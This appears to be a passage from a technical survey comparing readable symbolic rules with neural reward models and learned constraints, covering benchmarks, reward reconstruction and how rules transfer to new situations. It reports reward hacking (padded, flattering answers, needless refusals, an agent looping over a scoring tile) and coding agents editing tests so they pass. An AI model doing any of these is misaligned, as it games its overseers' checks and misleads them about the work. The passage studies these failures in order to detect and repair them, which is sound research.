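Equivalence checks can also help people who can't read formulas. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues built PICK, a tool that starts with several candidate rules, finds examples on which they differ, and has people accept or reject each example. PICK drops a candidate only after it conflicts with two answers, so one mistaken answer can't eliminate the right rule. Roy and Huang's learner also asks about runs on which formulas differ, but it assumes that every answer is correct.

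In the temporal-logic test, 50 people who were not assumed to know the logic judged pictures of coloured lights switching on and off, and ended up with the right formula 56 per cent of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in the logic wrote formulas for the same descriptions and were right 43 and 44 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours PICK's users, because the trained group had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK's candidates always included the correct one. PICK's users did clearly better on only one of the three problems. They made a median of 8 to 13 judgements per problem, according to slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) in *Eventually, Understanding*.

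A fairer comparison used rules about who may view or edit documents and other resources. Everyone chose among the same candidate rules, but only some people had PICK's examples. Of those who only read the rules, 40 to 46 per cent chose correctly, depending on the problem, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those who judged examples. Adding the rules to the examples made no significant difference.

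PICK can also help people notice that every candidate is wrong. In one problem about patterns for valid dates, none of the four candidates was correct. Only 26 per cent of those who read the patterns noticed, while 66 to 70 per cent of PICK's users rejected them all. Part of this gain may come from a general tendency to reject everything, because PICK's users also rejected every candidate more often in the document study, where one was correct. But ending up with no rule is usually safer than choosing a wrong one.

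*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes other aids for readers, including timeline diagrams and short explanations that match each part of a formula to the original request. Siu and colleagues' results with English text suggest that explanations alone may not help much. PICK instead has people judge specific examples, usually in pairs, so they don't have to imagine everything a rule permits.

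### When a neural network supplies the predicates

Every check so far depends on "red" having the same meaning in the rule a person reads, in the proof and in the robot's software. If a neural network detects red in a camera image, a proof of "never touch red" shows only that the robot never touches anything the network labels as red. The rule is still easy to read, but a reader will take "red" in its ordinary sense, which the network's labels may not match.

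Small error rates add up over repeated encounters. If a detector recognises 99 per cent of lava tiles and its errors are independent, the probability that it misses at least one tile in 50 encounters is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. These errors can also lead the robot towards lava, because a missed tile looks like an open shortcut.

When a rule depends on past events, one wrong reading can have a lasting effect. If a wet robot's detector mistakes a yellow-brown tile for brown, the automaton for the drying rule moves from "wet" to "dry". The robot is then allowed to recharge at any time before it next touches water, even if every later reading is correct.

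Sensor delays cause similar problems. *SPECOLA* (2026) checks temporal formulas in simulation, where software can read exact values from the simulator. The paper points out that sensors on physical robots report at different times and with different delays. If the signal for brown (drying off) arrives after the signal for yellow (recharging), the record shows the robot recharging before it dried off, even though it did them in the right order.

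Cho and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty on their real robot by attaching AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can locate, to the gripper, peg and hole, but a hospital can't put a marker on every hazard.

A rule with neural predicates is still easier to check than one network that scores everything. People can label a thousand photographs as "lava" or "not lava" and count the detector's mistakes, but they can't label each photograph with its correct reward in the same way. If the robot touches lava, they can also find out whether the detector missed the lava or the rule permitted touching it.

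### Changing one part

ILCL's first formula is easy to repair. Joining "always avoid red" to it with "and" removes the loophole for robots that start on green and makes the formula equivalent to the true rule, apart from the small differences in distance. The engineer doesn't need to move the bracket or understand the rest of the formula, and can repeat the equivalence check to see exactly which runs the change excludes. But someone would have to rewrite the formula about visiting order, because none of its parts corresponds to "green before blue".

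Logic programs are often easier to edit because each rule can stand alone. Deleting Baert's "never go west" leaves the other six rules at that junction unchanged. But exceptions create dependencies. If a rule flags every network call except those made by a package manager, broadening the definition of "package manager" also weakens the rule.

A reward program may be easy to edit, but changing one line can alter behavior that another line was meant to control. For example, the robot that loses 1.5 points for touching lava takes the detour, because the detour is worth 9 points and the lava route 8.5. If someone tries to make it hurry by raising the penalty for each step from half a point to one point, the four-step lava route is worth 6.5 points and the six-step detour only 6. The robot then walks through the lava, even though the lava penalty hasn't changed.

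The meaning of a rule with neural predicates depends on the networks that compute them. For example, retraining a lava detector changes what every rule that mentions lava means, even though the text of those rules stays the same.

### Taking a neural reward model apart

Neural reward models have no written rules to inspect, but researchers can break their scores into approximate parts. Movva and colleagues did this for the preferences used to train such models. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from a finished language model and reconstruct the reward it appears to have been trained to maximize. This requires the model's answers from before and after that training, but not the original reward model or the training records.

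They assume that training changed the probability of each answer as follows:

P_after(answer) = P_before(answer) × exp(R(answer)/β) / Z

This is the maximum-entropy model again, except that it starts from the probabilities the untrained model gives to answers instead of treating all answers with equal reward as equally likely. An answer that became much more common during training must have a high reward.

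Calculating Z would mean adding up every possible answer, so the method turns the problem into a guessing game. It mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the earlier version, and teaches a new network to pick out the trained model's answer:

P(answer i came from the trained model) = exp(R(i)) / sum of exp(R) over all the answers shown

If the network scores the trained model's answer 2 and three other answers 0 each, it assigns a probability of 71 per cent to the trained model's answer, which is the correct one. Training raises that probability over many such sets, and the resulting scores serve as the reconstructed reward.

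A sparse autoencoder then splits each score into a sum of features:

R = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c

Here fᵢ is the strength of a feature in the answer, and ωᵢ is the number of points the feature adds or subtracts per unit of strength. People work out what a feature means by looking at the answers in which it is strongest. In an invented example, they might find that an answer's score of 3 consists of 1.2 points for accuracy, 0.4 for clear structure and 1.4 for length.

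The method flags a feature if the points it adds to answers already known to exploit the reward, such as long-winded ones, are positive on average and more than two standard deviations above its usual average. For example, if length normally adds 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.4, an average of 1.4 points on these answers is 2.5 standard deviations above normal. Developers can then retrain the language model after removing or capping the points for length, or penalising length. They can also train it on answers that score well for other reasons.

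Beigi and colleagues tested this on three kinds of reward exploitation, including excessive length and needless refusals. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher, and language models trained on them did about as well as the originals in direct comparisons. More than 90 per cent of the answers that the features flagged as bad were bad. The repairs reduced the unwanted behaviour and kept the models' other abilities within 3 per cent of their original level.

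These forms of reading and repair are useful, and they work on text, where nobody has a complete list of predicates. But the parts are less exact than those of a formula, because the reconstruction is an approximation and a person may misname a feature after looking at only its strongest examples. Beigi and colleagues also accept that the reconstructed reward may not be the one the developers used, because they only want a reward that explains what changed in training.

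The method also has no equivalent of the search that found the route from green to red. It can score any answer someone gives it, but it can't prove that no answer exploits the reward in a new way. To find the features responsible for a problem, it needs examples of that problem. If all the bad examples are long-winded, a feature that rewards flattery could go unnoticed.

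## How inferred rules and neural reward models behave in new situations

If no test example triggers a flaw, it can go unnoticed until the situation changes. The layout may change while every predicate keeps its meaning, as when someone moves the lava. The layout may also stay the same while a more capable robot, or one that trains for longer, finds routes that an earlier robot missed. Or the new situation may contain something the rule has no predicate for, such as a patch of oil on a map described only by colours. A rule that handles one of these changes can still fail at another.

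### One recharge tile fewer

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show that a small change of layout can make a robot following a learned reward behave unsafely. They left out the water and the drying tiles and used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward for recharging while avoiding lava. The reward was a weighted sum of three yes-or-no features: on red, on yellow, and wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot that maximises this reward walks round the lava and recharges. They then removed the recharge tile in the top left of the map and changed nothing else. A safe route to another recharge tile remained, but the route with the highest reward now went through the lava.

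In an invented example of how this can happen, reaching yellow earns 10 points and ends the run, and touching lava deducts 2. On the lava route, the robot touches lava at the second step and reaches yellow at the fourth.

| Route | Steps to yellow | Value with a discount factor of 0.69 | Value with a discount factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route to the near yellow tile | 5 | 1.56 | 7.74 |
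| Route through lava | 4 | 1.31 | 6.34 |
| Safe route to the far yellow tile | 8 | 0.51 | 6.63 |

With the near tile in place, the robot takes the safe route, which is worth 1.56. Without it, the route through the lava is worth 1.31 and the long way round is worth 0.51. Any lava penalty above about 1.5 points explains the behaviour on the first map, but a penalty of about 3.7 is needed to keep the robot out of the lava on the second. The demonstrations contain no evidence that the penalty should be that high.

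Raising the discount factor to 0.95 would fix the second map, since the long route would then be worth slightly more than the lava route. But this value would fail if the safe route took ten steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues accept that someone could find a discount factor that works for each map, but point out that this would defeat the purpose of learning the task automatically.

This was a simple feature-based reward, not a neural network, so the case is not direct evidence about neural reward models. But a network that scores each step and adds up the discounted scores could fail in the same way, because the adding up causes the problem. The comparison with temporal logic is also uneven, because it sets a learned penalty against a handwritten prohibition. The researchers wrote the formula that kept the robot out of the lava, "never touch red", and the robot learned only the drying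 rule.

### How well current methods learn a prohibition

A fairer comparison needs a prohibition that is also learned. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of tests for this, which later papers have reused. Five of the tests use simulated robots, each with a limit on its horizontal position, such as x ≥ −3. The robot can earn more reward by crossing the limit. Two more tests use recordings of highway traffic, cut into 3,041 scenarios, in which a car must either stay below 40 metres per second or keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

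Nobody knows exactly which limits real drivers follow, so Liu and colleagues chose the limits themselves, trained agents to obey them, and used those agents to produce the demonstrations. The tests measure the violation rate and the feasible reward, which is the reward the agent collects before its first violation. The feasible reward exposes methods that stay safe by doing almost nothing.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer | Highway speed | Highway distance |
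|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 42% | 14% | 19% |
| BC2L | 47% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 84% | 33% | 33% |
| MECL | 40% | 0% | 73% | 19% | 88% | 31% | 41% |
| VICRL | 0% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 59% | 24% | 31% |

MECL is Anwar and colleagues' neural method. BC2L trains an ordinary classifier to separate demonstrations from the agent's own trajectories, and GACL turns a similar classifier's output into a penalty on the reward. GACL has the lowest violation rates on the highway, but its feasible rewards there are −19.3 and −17.0, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL.

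Liu and colleagues' own method, VICRL, gives each state and action a Beta distribution over possible scores between 0 and 1, instead of the single score that MECL gives. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) both average 0.5, but the first is much more spread out, which suits a state that the demonstrations barely cover. The agent has to satisfy constraints sampled from these distributions, so it is more cautious where there is little evidence. The VICRL agent still broke the swimmer's one-line rule in 59 per cent of runs.

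Papadopoulos and Vouros report more recent scores. They collected 40 demonstrations per task from people steering simulated robots with a keyboard. One task is to reach goals among several obstacles, and another is to move in a circle without crossing a boundary. A higher cost means more unsafe behaviour.

| Method | Obstacles: cost | Obstacles: reward | Boundary: cost | Boundary: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
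| Human demonstrators | 0 | 11.4 | 0 | 24.3 |
| SAC, no constraint | 49.2 | 27.5 | 392.2 | 58.8 |
| Anwar and colleagues' method, original settings | 62.6 | 23.2 | 177.9 | 28.4 |
| The same method, VICRL's settings | 42.8 | −0.5 | 34.1 | 8.2 |
| VICRL | 63.0 | 21.9 | 5.5 | 26.3 |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros's method | 34.2 | 5.3 | 29.3 | 27.1 |

On the obstacle task, the robot was less safe with two of the learned constraints than when trained with SAC, a standard algorithm, and no constraint. The methods that learned those two constraints build on a different algorithm, PPO, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But PPO without a constraint had a cost of 57 or 61, depending on its settings, so the learned constraints still gave no benefit. On the boundary task, VICRL removed about 99 per cent of the cost. A single boundary may be easier to learn from 40 demonstrations than several scattered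 obstacles.

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that their method produced far fewer violations than the leading method that learns from fixed recordings. Like most of the methods in the tables, its main version learns the constraint as a neural network, even where the true rule is one short inequality.

These scores measure how well a method recovers a constraint, but they are weak evidence of how it will behave in new situations, because the agent in the robot tests has the same limit, body and reward as in training. A network can score well on these tests and still fail when any of the three changes.

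### A price or a limit

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens after such a change. Their learner knows the task's reward and sees an expert give some of it up. The learner can explain this with either a reward correction, which is a number added to the reward in certain states, or a constraint, which is a separate cost with a limit on its total.

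In one example, an unsafe route earns 2 points and a safe route earns 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A reward correction of −1.5 at the unsafe state explains this choice, because it lowers the unsafe route's total to 0.5. In a new environment with different winds and rewards, the unsafe route earns 2.5 points and the safe one 0.5. The same correction lowers the unsafe route's total only to 1, which is still higher than the safe route's. A constraint that forbids the unsafe state leads to the safe route in both environments.

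Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint, meaning one with a limit of zero, partly carries over to a new environment. It blocks any forbidden action that would have increased the reward in both environments. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that wouldn't have increased the reward in the old environment, because the expert's behaviour there gave no evidence about whether they were forbidden.

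The guarantee also covers particular states and actions rather than kinds of state. If someone moves the lava three tiles to the left, a constraint on the old tiles keeps the robot off harmless floor and lets it enter the lava. The rule "never touch red" still applies after the move because it uses a predicate. Baert's traffic rules carried over to a larger road layout for the same reason, although a person had to update the definition of "on the road".

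In Yue and colleagues' experiments, an agent crossed four small grids with forbidden cells. Reaching the goal earned 1 point in the original grids and 2, 7, 7 and 15 points in the new ones, where the chance of a random move also doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. The learned constraints kept the agent out of the forbidden cells and let it match the expert's reward, but the learned corrections led to unsafe behaviour in the new grids.

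The corrections were quicker to learn. Ignoring other constants, Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples is larger for constraints than for corrections by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

A large enough prize outweighs any fixed penalty, so raising the prize is a fair test only if the expert was following a real prohibition. Someone who avoids a puddle to keep their shoes dry will walk through it for a prize 15 times as large. A learner that had inferred a ban on puddles would then take the wrong route, unlike one that had inferred a penalty. All the experts in these experiments obeyed hard rules, so the results can't show how often people do.

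Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that learning a constraint through ordinary inverse reinforcement learning loses nothing. The usual method solves three nested problems:

max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

Here r is the known reward, c is the cost to be learned, λ is the multiplier that weights the cost, π is the learner's policy and π_E is the expert's. J(π, f) is the average total of f when following π. Only the product λc appears in the formula, so a learner that can scale c up or down doesn't need λ. This removes one of the three problems and leaves inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

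On Liu and colleagues' five robots, the simpler method, with a few changes to stabilise training, earned more feasible reward than MECL on all four summary statistics that Hugessen and colleagues used. It also had fewer violations on three of them. These differences were statistically significant. But results varied widely between runs, and the two methods used different training algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that their method is always better.

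Hugessen and colleagues also say that the learned cost transfers as well as one from the longer method, which seems to contradict Yue and colleagues. But in the new environment, Yue and colleagues keep the correction at its old size, while Hugessen and colleagues propose treating the cost as a constraint again and finding a new multiplier, λ. In the example with two routes, the learned cost of the unsafe state is 1.5, so the safe route wins again once 2.5 − 1.5λ falls below 0.5. Training would therefore raise λ until it exceeded 4/3. Safety seems to depend much more on whether the robot treats the cost as a fixed penalty or as a limit than on which procedure produced it. However, Hugessen and colleagues support this with an argument, and their main experiments involve no transfer.

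Neural networks make it hard to set a limit of exactly zero. A network may score an acceptable step at 0.99 but never quite 1, so every step seems to break the constraint a little. Anwar and colleagues point out that a limit of zero would rule out every policy, so they use a small positive limit. Yue and colleagues' guarantee then no longer holds, because a violation late in a run can be discounted until it fits under the limit. Yue and colleagues still expect a learned constraint to do better than a correction, since changes in the reward don't affect the constraint. A symbolic rule avoids the problem because a tile either counts as red or doesn't, but the training method can bring the problem back, as it did when ILCL enforced its formulas through an adjustable penalty.

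A learned constraint may not suit a different robot, even when the map and the reward stay the same. In Qadri and colleagues' example of the car among trees, the constraint depends on the demonstrator's brakes. Yue and colleagues bound how much reward a transferred constraint can lose, and this bound grows as the effects of actions differ more between the two environments. A readable rule about the trees would suit any car, but someone would first have to separate the effect of the trees on the learned constraint from the effect of braking distance.

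### A stronger optimiser

A reward can also fail when the only change is a more intensive search for high scores. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers from a language model contains a phrase that causes a reward model to wrongly give the answer its top score. If the language model writes one answer per question, users almost never see the phrase. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of keeping a flawed answer rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 1,000 answers, it is about 63 per cent. The reward model still scores about 99.9 per cent of ordinary answers correctly, but keeping the highest-scoring answer favours those it wrongly scores highly.

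Training a policy on a reward is a more powerful search than picking the best of 1,000 candidates. One result is overly long answers. Thorough answers are often long, so a reward model can learn to score length itself, and then the easiest way to raise the score is to add words. A 2026 method by Beigi and colleagues reduced this excess length in language models.

Votes can teach a reward model misleading associations, such as the one Movva and colleagues found in 2026 between sustainability and losing answers. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, their reward model trained on LMArena votes scored well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which means it had learned to prefer the wrong answers. A language model that optimised its scores more strongly would probably become less safe.

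Explicit rules can be exploited too. Anwar and colleagues (2021) built a small game in which an agent is meant to sail clockwise round a track and earns 3 points whenever it moves onto a golden tile. An agent trained on this rule instead moves back and forth over one golden tile. If a third of the tiles were golden, a full lap would earn an average of 1 point per step, while stepping off a golden tile and back on would earn 1.5. The scoring rule is a single readable sentence, but the loophole isn't obvious from reading it.

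In that game, Anwar and colleagues' method trained a neural network on demonstrations of an expert sailing round the track. The network learned a constraint that ruled out the back-and-forth trick, and an agent trained under that constraint performed as well as the expert. A variant of GAIL did equally well. A learned constraint can therefore close a loophole in a handwritten reward, even if nobody can read the constraint.

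Software tests are another kind of explicit rule, since a program either passes them or fails. In 2026, Dai and Wang drew a set of rules from recorded failures of coding agents, one of which forbids changing a test to make it pass. An agent that changes a test this way still literally satisfies the rule "all tests pass". That rule describes a result people normally get by fixing the code, and a capable agent found an easier way to get it. The flaw doesn't come from how the rule was learned or from a neural network.

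A yes-or-no rule limits one kind of exploitation because it gives no extra reward once a trajectory satisfies it, so satisfying it in extreme ways gains nothing. A neural reward model, by contrast, can keep giving higher rewards for longer or more flattering answers.

A separate reward usually remains, however, and it pushes the policy to the edge of what the rule permits, where small errors in the rule matter a great deal. For example, suppose a robot gets more reward the further back it goes, and the true limit is x ≥ −3. If the learner infers −2.98, the robot loses 0.02 units of permitted floor. If it infers −3.05, a weakly trained robot may seldom go that far, but a well-trained one stops just short of −3.05 and breaks the true rule on every run. A person who sees the inferred limit can change it to −2.9 to be safe.

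Lowering the score at which a state counts as unsafe also makes a neural constraint stricter. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, set this threshold between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the robot. The effect is harder to predict than that of moving a rule's limit by a tenth of a unit, because the boundary may shift far in one place and hardly at all in another.

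Yang and Sibai use their learned constraint in a way that no reward can outbid. They train a safety filter, which sits between the robot's controller and its motors and changes a command only when it would be unsafe. The filter relies on a control barrier function B(x), which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and it permits only commands that satisfy

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, B can be its distance from the wall minus 1. With α(B) = B, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 3 metres away, at 0.5 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, and not at all from 1 metre away. The controller's reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger prize behind the wall has no effect on the speed limit.

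One method learns a neural constraint from demonstrations, uses it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural barrier function on those labels to filter out unsafe actions. In four simulations, including a car and a quadcopter, these filters did better than two earlier methods and about as well as filters trained on the true labels. However, errors in the learned labels carry over to the filter. If the expert avoided a safe area for some other reason, the filter may block it. If the network labels a dangerous state as safe, the filter will let the robot enter it, and a stronger controller may be more likely to reach that state.

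Several of the learning methods in earlier sections, including ILCL and GRACE, use the loopholes that a policy exploits to improve the rule. This closes the loopholes that the training policy can reach. A stronger policy may later find others, whether the rule is a network or a formula. If the rule is a formula and the model of the world is finite, a program can at least search for all of them in advance.

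### When the rule has no word for the hazard

The robot's colour map shows a patch of oil on a grey tile as an ordinary grey tile. The rule "never touch red" permits touching it, and so does every other formula made from the same predicates. More demonstrations of people stepping round the oil wouldn't help, because the recordings would show only grey tiles that people sometimes avoid.

A network that works from camera images can learn to avoid the oil without anyone naming it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* trained reward networks on the screens of Atari games. A symbolic learner would first have needed detectors for objects such as balls, ships and walls. The same paper used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which people can easily judge but would struggle to define with a formula.

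Neural models also have the advantage when the state consists of many numbers without obvious names, such as the 113 measurements from Anwar and colleagues' four-legged robot. GRACE's reward programs did worst relative to neural methods on the most complicated robot. On text, the best neural reward model that Xie and colleagues tested scored higher on average than any of their judges with written criteria.

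Even if the network can detect the oil, when no training image contained any, nothing in its training determines whether it gives the tile a high or low score. A purely neural model also isn't always better on raw images, at least when someone can name the relevant objects. SYNAPSE's programs, which combined neural detectors with written conditions, did better in an unfamiliar part of the campus than networks that evaluated the whole image.

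Another option is to penalize unfamiliar states. Papadopoulos and Vouros train a network to estimate the probability that a state belongs with the demonstrations, and in doubtful states they replace the task's reward with the logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.1 points at a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 points at 0.01. Oil would probably look unfamiliar and so receive a large penalty.

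A new rug would also look unfamiliar, and the robot cannot tell that the rug is harmless. On the obstacle task, this method had the lowest cost of any learned method but earned less than half of the human demonstrators' reward. Shah and colleagues' list of forbidden tiles has a similar problem, but a person can cross a harmless tile off the list. Correcting the network would take new demonstrations that include the rug.

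### Do supplied predicates explain the symbolic advantage?

Symbolic methods did better in most of the direct comparisons in earlier sections, but people often gave them more to start with. The table lists what each method received. The comparison by Yue and colleagues uses no formulas, but it shows what a hard limit contributes without predicates.

| Comparison | Data | Supplied by hand | Outcome |
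|---|---|---|---|
| Formula against feature-based reward, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | The same five demonstrations | Colours for both, and the lava rule for the formula | After the map changed, the reward led through lava and the formula did not |
| Constraint against reward correction, Yue and colleagues | The same simulated experts | The task's reward for both, no predicates | In four new grids, the constraint was safe and the correction was not |
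| ILCL against five other methods, Cho and colleagues | 20 or 100 demonstrations for every method | The relevant measurements for every method, temporal operators for ILCL | ILCL broke the rules least in new surroundings, but still in 63% of runs on the peg task |
| GRACE against GAIL, Sapora and colleagues | 8 demonstrations against 2,000 | Exact codes for objects and colours for GRACE, images for GAIL | 35% success against 20% on a new door task |
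| SYNAPSE against neural networks, Modak and colleagues | 29 demonstrations against 224 labelled images | Users' explanations and object detectors for SYNAPSE | 50% overlap against 30% for pulling over in a new area |
| Rubrics with Qwen3-8B against a reward model of the same size, Xie and colleagues | 70 preference pairs against 26 million | No predicates, but a language model that already judged well | 80.9% against 78.2% on RewardBench 2 |
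| Rubrics with Llama-3.1-8B against a reward model built on it, Xie and colleagues | 70 preference pairs against millions | No predicates, and a weaker language model as judge | 45.4% against 86.5% on RewardBench 2 |

GRACE and SYNAPSE were given predicates, which could explain much of their advantage over neural models that had to learn from images which objects mattered. The two comparisons with rubrics suggest something similar for text. Criteria drawn from the same 70 pairs outperformed a neural reward model with one judge but did much worse than a neural reward model with another, so most of the difference came from what the judge had already learned.

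Predicates can't explain ILCL's results in the same way, because all six methods received the relevant measurements. ILCL's advantage was that it searched for rules in temporal logic, the language the researchers had used to write the hidden rules. A neural constraint with a memory of past steps would have been a harder test for ILCL than the three competing methods that had no memory.

In the lava case, both methods had access to the colours. The formula did better because it included a prohibition that a person had supplied. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that a learned prohibition can give the same protection without symbols, as long as the dangerous places don't move. If they do, the robot needs a predicate that recognises them. The clearest evidence is Baert's comparison of traffic rules with a list of forbidden moves, in which only the agents with rules avoided all violations.

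Choosing the inputs by hand also helps neural constraints. When Anwar and colleagues retrained their network on position alone, to suit the point-shaped robot, they built in the information that the rule was about position, which is close to what a supplied predicate does. Sapora and colleagues could run the same kind of test by training GAIL's reward network on the object codes that GRACE's programs read. Any lead that GRACE kept would then be due to the programs themselves and to what the language model had already learned before writing them.
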